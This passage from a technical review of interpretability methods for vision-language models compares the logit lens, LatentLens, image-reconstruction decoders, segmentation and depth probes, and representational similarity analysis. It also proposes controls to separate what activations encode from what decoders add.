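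According to *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the logit lens often works poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, because information about objects spreads from the image tokens to the text tokens. Fine-tuning with labelled boxes made the decoded words match their patches better. But this trains the model to be readable, so the improved maps don't describe the original model.

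### Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens compares every layer with vectors meant for the last one, so an image token in an early layer could resemble language and still look unreadable through it. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing image tokens with the activations of words inside sentences. They ran about three million short captions through the language model and stored word activations from eight layers. For each image token, they retrieved the five activations with the highest cosine similarity from any of the stored layers.

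The LatentLens paper compared its method with the logit lens and with a simpler lookup that uses the model's input vectors for single words. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of each method's five results described the patch or something related to it. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all layers, GPT-5 accepted 68% of tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the input vectors and 24% with the logit lens.

With LatentLens, most tokens in the nine models the researchers trained were readable from the first layer. Even at the language model's input, image tokens often resembled text activations from layers 8 to 16 more than those from the early layers. So words appeared late in earlier studies partly because of the comparison vectors those studies used. The method worked less well on some existing models. About 55–62% of tokens were readable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33–35% in LLaVA-NeXT-34B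 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

These percentages don't measure how well the words locate objects, because the judge saw a box around the token and its eight neighbours and could also accept a word for something elsewhere in the image. With five chances per token, some words will also fit by accident. Scoring the words retrieved for a different picture would give the rate expected by chance.

The logit lens can also predict text instead of describing it. On a picture of written text, it gave plausible next words, while LatentLens retrieved words that matched those in the picture. At one token, for example, LatentLens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato".

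LatentLens returns the whole caption around the matched word, but the words after the matched one can't have affected the match, because in these language models a word's activation depends only on that word and earlier ones. For example, if an image token matches "cup" in "a white cup next to a book", the word "white" may have contributed to the match, but the match isn't evidence that the image token's activation encodes the spatial relation "next to a book".

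Other methods generate a new description. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a separate prompt and lets a language model continue the text. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Such a decoder could answer "What is to the left of the book?", which a list of nearest words can't answer. But it could also guess "a cup" because cups often stand near books. One could check this by swapping the objects in the picture and asking the same question about the new activation. If the decoder is relying on the activation, its answer should change.

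### Two cups on a table

Suppose the picture shows a white cup on the left and another on the right. A list of decoded words might contain "cup", "white" and "table". Placing each word at its token's position in the grid gives a rough map, which has more information than the list but still omits a lot.

| Change to the picture | List of words | Words on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The right-hand cup moves further right | No change | The word "cup" moves |
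| The cups move together until they touch | No change | One block of "cup", which could be one object or two |
| One cup turns, so its handle points the other way | No change | No change, unless a word describes the handle |
| One cup becomes larger and moves further away, so it covers the same patches | No change | No change, unless a word describes distance |

The locations in the last column come from the grid, and the words supply only the labels. These locations can be wrong. In the model that Kravets and colleagues built from CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the most active token for an object usually lay outside that object.

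A person could add phrases for these facts to the vocabulary, such as "handle on the left". A lookup could still miss them, because it returns what is most similar overall, and a cup's handle may contribute very little to the vector. Theodoridis and colleagues also found orientation the hardest property to read with probes, so the decoder may not be the reason it is missing from a word list.

### Training a decoder to draw

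A picture can show the handle, the gap between the cups and their sizes all at once. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained decoders to produce such pictures from vision encoders. They kept the encoder *E* frozen, ran photographs *x* through it, and trained a second network *R* to minimise

‖*x* − *R*(*E*(*x*))‖²

averaged over about 115,000 photographs. *R* has four transformer layers, followed by layers that enlarge the grid of patches to the size of the photograph. The researchers then tested it on photographs it hadn't seen.

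SigLIP and SigLIP 2 both learn to match images with captions, but SigLIP 2 also learns to write captions and to predict hidden parts of images, among other tasks. Pictures decoded from SigLIP 2 were closer to the originals than those decoded from SigLIP at all four resolutions tested. The extra tasks are the most likely reason, though SigLIP 2's training data also covered more languages.

The researchers measured closeness by running the original and the reconstruction through CLIP or SigLIP 2 and comparing the two summary vectors. Such vectors can be insensitive to spatial relations, so swapping the cup and the book might hardly lower the similarity score. Testing whether the decoder preserved the layout would require comparing the objects' positions in the two pictures.

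Good reconstructions are also less surprising given how many numbers the encoder outputs. For a 224-pixel image, the smallest encoders output 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image itself contains (224 × 224 × 3), so they don't have to compress anything. *VFMF* (2025) notes that many visual features with this much capacity are approximately invertible, and that compressing them with PCA first makes the reconstructions blurry. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that deeper layers keep what an image is about but lose appearance and spatial detail.

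*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) reconstructed vectors instead of pixels. It trained networks to recover the vision encoder's patch vectors from the projector's output, to map where in an image the projector loses the most information. In LLaVA, captions of COCO photographs scored 74 for the quarter of images with the greatest loss and 87 for the quarter with the least. But across all images, the rank correlation between loss and caption score was only −0.08, and in Qwen2.5-VL it was zero. Much of the lost detail therefore seems not to matter for captions, although it could still matter for spatial questions.

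### Detail that the activation lacks

Suppose an activation records that there is a black cup on a white table, but not which side it is on. If black is 0, white is 1 and both sides are equally likely, a decoder trained to minimize squared error gives both places the value 0.5, so it draws two grey cups. A generator trained to make realistic pictures would draw one black cup on one side. That picture looks better, but it is misleading because it hides the uncertainty.

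*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) makes this precise for decoders that sharpen low-resolution images. In one example, an image of buildings in good condition and a version altered to show them in poor condition look almost the same at low resolution, so no decoder can tell from the low-resolution image alone which is correct. In another, removing a group of houses changes the low-resolution image, so any decoder consistent with its input will draw something similar there.

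A researcher can test whether a cup's handle in a decoded picture came from the activation by editing the handle out of the original photograph and running the edited version through the encoder. If the activation doesn't change, the decoder must have added the handle itself. If the activation does change, the new decoded picture should have no handle.

Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a matrix that turns the patch vectors of grey photographs into those of the colour versions, then applied it to new grey photographs and decoded the results. Skin, grass and sky came out in believable colours. They conclude that the encoder's space reflects knowledge of the typical colours of things. But a grey photograph of a blue cup doesn't show that the cup is blue, so the colour in the decoded picture can only be a guess based on what such objects usually look like.

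Some methods generate pictures for a word instead of decoding a particular activation. *MIMIC* (2025) searches for images that lead a VLM to a target word, and its pictures for "scuba diving" include bubbles. To keep the pictures realistic, it steers them towards statistics of real encoder activations, or of activations for images generated by Stable Diffusion 3. The bubbles may reflect what the VLM associates with scuba diving, or what those reference images contained.

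### Pictures from inside the language model

Vision encoders are easier to invert than the language model's layers, where image tokens no longer have to resemble an image. Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, built their own VLM from the text model Qwen2.5-7B and trained an image generator to rebuild facial images from its activations. The first results showed a blurred facial outline, but the researchers later warned that it might come from what the generator had learned about faces. In a further test, the generator produced clear faces from the image codes that enter the language model, but only noise from the activations that leave it.

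They conclude that the activations contain "approximately zero recoverable visual information". The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because a different decoder might have succeeded. Their model is also unusual. They fine-tuned it on only 1,000 skin images with written analyses, and the error on the text was about the same with 50 examples (2.60) as with 1,000 (2.58). They attribute this to the dermatology knowledge already in Qwen2.5. The model may therefore have learned to write plausible analyses with little use of the image, in which case its training would not have required it to preserve the visual information.

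Evidence from ordinary VLMs also contradicts the claim, since decoders can recover outlines and positions from their language-model layers.

### Segmentation maps

A segmentation map gives each place in an image a class, such as "cup" or "table". The simplest way to decode one is with the logit lens. *DenseMLLM* (2026) takes a list of classes and assigns each image token the class with the highest score. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a gap between two cups that is narrower than a token can disappear unless the model zooms in. The model was built to produce such maps, so its success doesn't show that other VLMs contain them.

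Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, looked for maps in existing models. They read the value vectors, which attention adds up to pass image information to a token. In one test, they ran a class name through LLaVA-OneVision-7B and selected the image positions whose value vectors had the highest dot product with the resulting vector. In another, they trained a linear classifier on five labelled images. They also matched corresponding points, such as the same body part on two animals, by finding the nearest vectors. Higher scores are better in every column.

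| Vectors | Five-example segmentation | Segmentation by class name | Segmentation by description | Matching points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector output | 24.2 | 51.1 | 59.6 | 36.9 |
| Best value vectors in the language model | 26.2 | 54.6 | 64.8 | 46.1 |
| SigLIP before VLM training | 27.3 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 41.6 |

The language model appears to improve the information it receives from the projector. However, the comparison favours the language model, because the middle row gives the best result from any layer and attention head, while the projector has only one output. The original SigLIP still did better on two of the three segmentation tests shown, so VLM training seems to have lost some detail.

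Segmentation was best around layers 14 and 15 and then declined steeply. Neo and colleagues found that the logit lens worked best in later layers of LLaVA-1.5. Image tokens may therefore become easier to read as words in later layers but less useful for locating an object's outline, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models and the vectors differ.

These decoders are simple, and the vectors they decode feed into later tokens through attention. This makes it more plausible that the model can use the maps, but Liu and colleagues also found cases where it apparently didn't. For a third of the art-style questions in the BLINK benchmark, the value vectors contained the right information but the model's answer did not reflect it.

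### Depth maps

Depth decoders are usually much more powerful. In *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026), the decoder combines the outputs of three vision encoder layers with the language model's final activations at the image tokens, and outputs a distance for every pixel. A good depth map could therefore come entirely from the vision encoder. The decoder in *DepthEvidence* (2026) also receives features from the original image and the camera's settings, so it could in principle estimate depth without the VLM.

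In *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (2025), most of the layout clearly comes from elsewhere. The VLM produces four depth tokens *T*, and each one selects from a grid of features *F* that a separate depth model, Depth Anything, has computed from the same image:

depth map = softmax(*T* · *F*ᵀ)

The final map is the average of the four. Because *T* is a single vector and *F* has an entry for every location, the outlines in the map come from *F*. Combining the depth tokens from one photograph with the grid from another would show how much the VLM contributes.

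*Learning Geometric Representations from Videos for Spatial Intelligent Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a depth decoder, trained on the language model's activations, to teach the model to represent distance in its image tokens. If the decoder works after training, the activations contain depth information, but that information may be there only because of the training.

None of these four papers set out to interpret an existing VLM. To do that, the VLM should stay frozen and the decoder should receive activations from only one layer. Training the same decoder on raw pixels would then show how much of the map it can infer without the VLM's activations.

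### A decoded map and a drawn map

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) shows why an input-only comparison is needed. The benchmark pairs pictures of coloured blocks on flat ground with questions about the blocks' true arrangement, which can differ from their arrangement in the picture. In one scene, a cube 1.12 units wide can pass through a 1.85-unit gap between two objects, but it looks too wide because it is closer to the camera. In the picture, the cube spans 132 pixels and the gap only 60.

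In Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, a linear probe could read each object's position on the ground from the language model's activations. It did about as well as a reader given only exact pixel measurements. As Dan concludes, the information in the picture had therefore reached the language model. But the result doesn't show that the model had computed the ground layout, because the probe itself may have converted picture positions into ground positions.

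Dan also asked the models to draw the scene from above. In the maps drawn by the 4B and 8B models, the ratio of depth to width was only 0.25 and 0.31 of its true value. At 0.25, two blocks four units apart in both depth and width would be drawn one unit apart in depth for every four in width. The model's own map therefore differs from the probe's map of the same scene. The drawn map is better evidence of what the model can use, though drawing is itself difficult and may add errors.

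The answer can also change form before the output. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in both a Qwen and a OneVision model, the image representations of two objects encode which one is closer. This was hard to read directly at the last token, but a probe there could predict the letter of the correct option with up to 91.3% accuracy in Qwen and 85.3% in OneVision. A decoder that looked only for depth at that token would have missed the answer because it was encoded as a letter.

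### Distances between activations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't train a decoder at all. It tests whether inputs that are similar in some respect also have similar activations. For every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, the researcher calculates the distance between their activations and a predicted distance, such as how far apart the cup is in the two pictures:

RSA score = correlation of ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖ with ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ‖

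where *p* is the cup's position. Take four pictures with the cup in columns 1, 2, 3 and 4. The six distances between columns are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

| How the activations encode the column | Distances between activations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly along a straight line | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Evenly along a half circle | 1, 1, 1, 1.73, 1.73, 2 | 0.97 |
| Evenly around a full circle | 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 2, 2, 1.41 | 0.32 |
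| Four perpendicular vectors | All 1.41 | Undefined |

A linear probe could decode the column perfectly from the four perpendicular vectors, but RSA shows that they don't form a map. RSA also tolerates a moderate curve, which linear regression handles less well.

Assouel and colleagues applied RSA to Qwen2-VL-7B as it described the one object that a caption left out. They compared activations with two predicted patterns, one based only on an object's position and the other only on its colour and shape. At the last token, RSA confirmed that position comes first and features later. At the words for objects already described, the order was reversed, with features first and position in the middle layers. This fits a process in which the model finds a described object by its features, then retrieves its location. Changing the position information in the image tokens' value vectors in layers 5–15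 also affected the answers, so the pattern isn't only a correlation.

A predicted pattern that only distinguishes "same position" from "different position" would also match perpendicular codes, so testing for a map with RSA requires graded distances. RSA also gives most weight to whatever varies most, so if position accounts for a very small part of the activation, the score can be close to zero even when a probe works well. A high score may simply reflect pixel overlap, because pictures with the cup in neighbouring columns share more pixels than pictures with the cup far apart.

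### Controls for a decoder

Four controls help to separate what the activation contains from what the decoder or the input supplies.

- **Shuffled tokens.** Train a decoder on patch vectors in random order. If it still puts the cup in the right place, the vectors themselves contain position. If it fails, an ordinary decoder probably takes the layout from the grid.
- **Blank images.** Decode the activations for a plain grey image. Any face, floor or horizon that appears comes from the decoder.
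- **Untrained models.** Repeat the procedure on an encoder with random weights. It may preserve most of the image, so a good picture alone doesn't show what the encoder has learned. A trained encoder could even do worse, because its training may encourage it to discard detail.
- **Edited activations.** Change the activation so that one object should move, then check both the decoded picture and the model's answer.

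The last control is the most informative, because it has four possible results.

| | The model's answer changes | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The cup moves in the decoded picture | The decoder and the model probably use the same information | The decoder reads a copy that the model ignores |
| The cup stays in place | The model uses something the decoder misses | The edit probably failed |

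Published experiments cover parts of this test. Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a matrix that swaps red and blue in the patch vectors of 1,024 photographs. When they applied it to the vectors of new photographs, the decoded pictures looked almost the same as if they had swapped the colours in the photographs themselves. They had trained the decoder separately, so it couldn't have learned the edit. But the matrix changes every patch in the same way and doesn't move anything in the picture, and the experiment included no language model to question. Kravets and colleagues edited single objects and checked the model's descriptions. Assouel and colleagues swapped the positions encoded in two objects' keys and changed the model's answer, but neither group decoded pictures.

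A combined test could apply the same kind of position swap to the patch vectors before passing them to both the decoder and the language model. The edit should move one cup and leave the other in place, so that a general disturbance isn't mistaken for success.

### Is a decoded picture an interpretation?

A picture is arguably the ideal way to explain visual content. People take in a layout at a glance, and they don't have to choose in advance which relations matter. A picture also keeps detail that is lost when the content is named.

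Viewers of a decoded picture may work out spatial relations that the model has not. Someone who looks at a decoded picture of the table can see that the cup is to the left of the book, and a linear probe can subtract two stored positions, but neither result shows that the model has made the comparison. A faithful reconstruction of one of Zhou's construction scenes would show a worker standing far from an excavator, even though Qwen labelled most such scenes as hazards.

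A decoded picture is itself a representation that a person has to interpret. It shows which details of the image are still present at a given layer, provided that controls rule out guessing by the decoder. A depth map or a map of objects goes further because its values have defined meanings and can be checked against the scene. Either map becomes an interpretation of the model when it comes with a claim about which parts the model uses, for example that the answer depends on the cup's horizontal position in the map. One can test that claim by changing the cup's position in the activation and seeing whether the answer changes.
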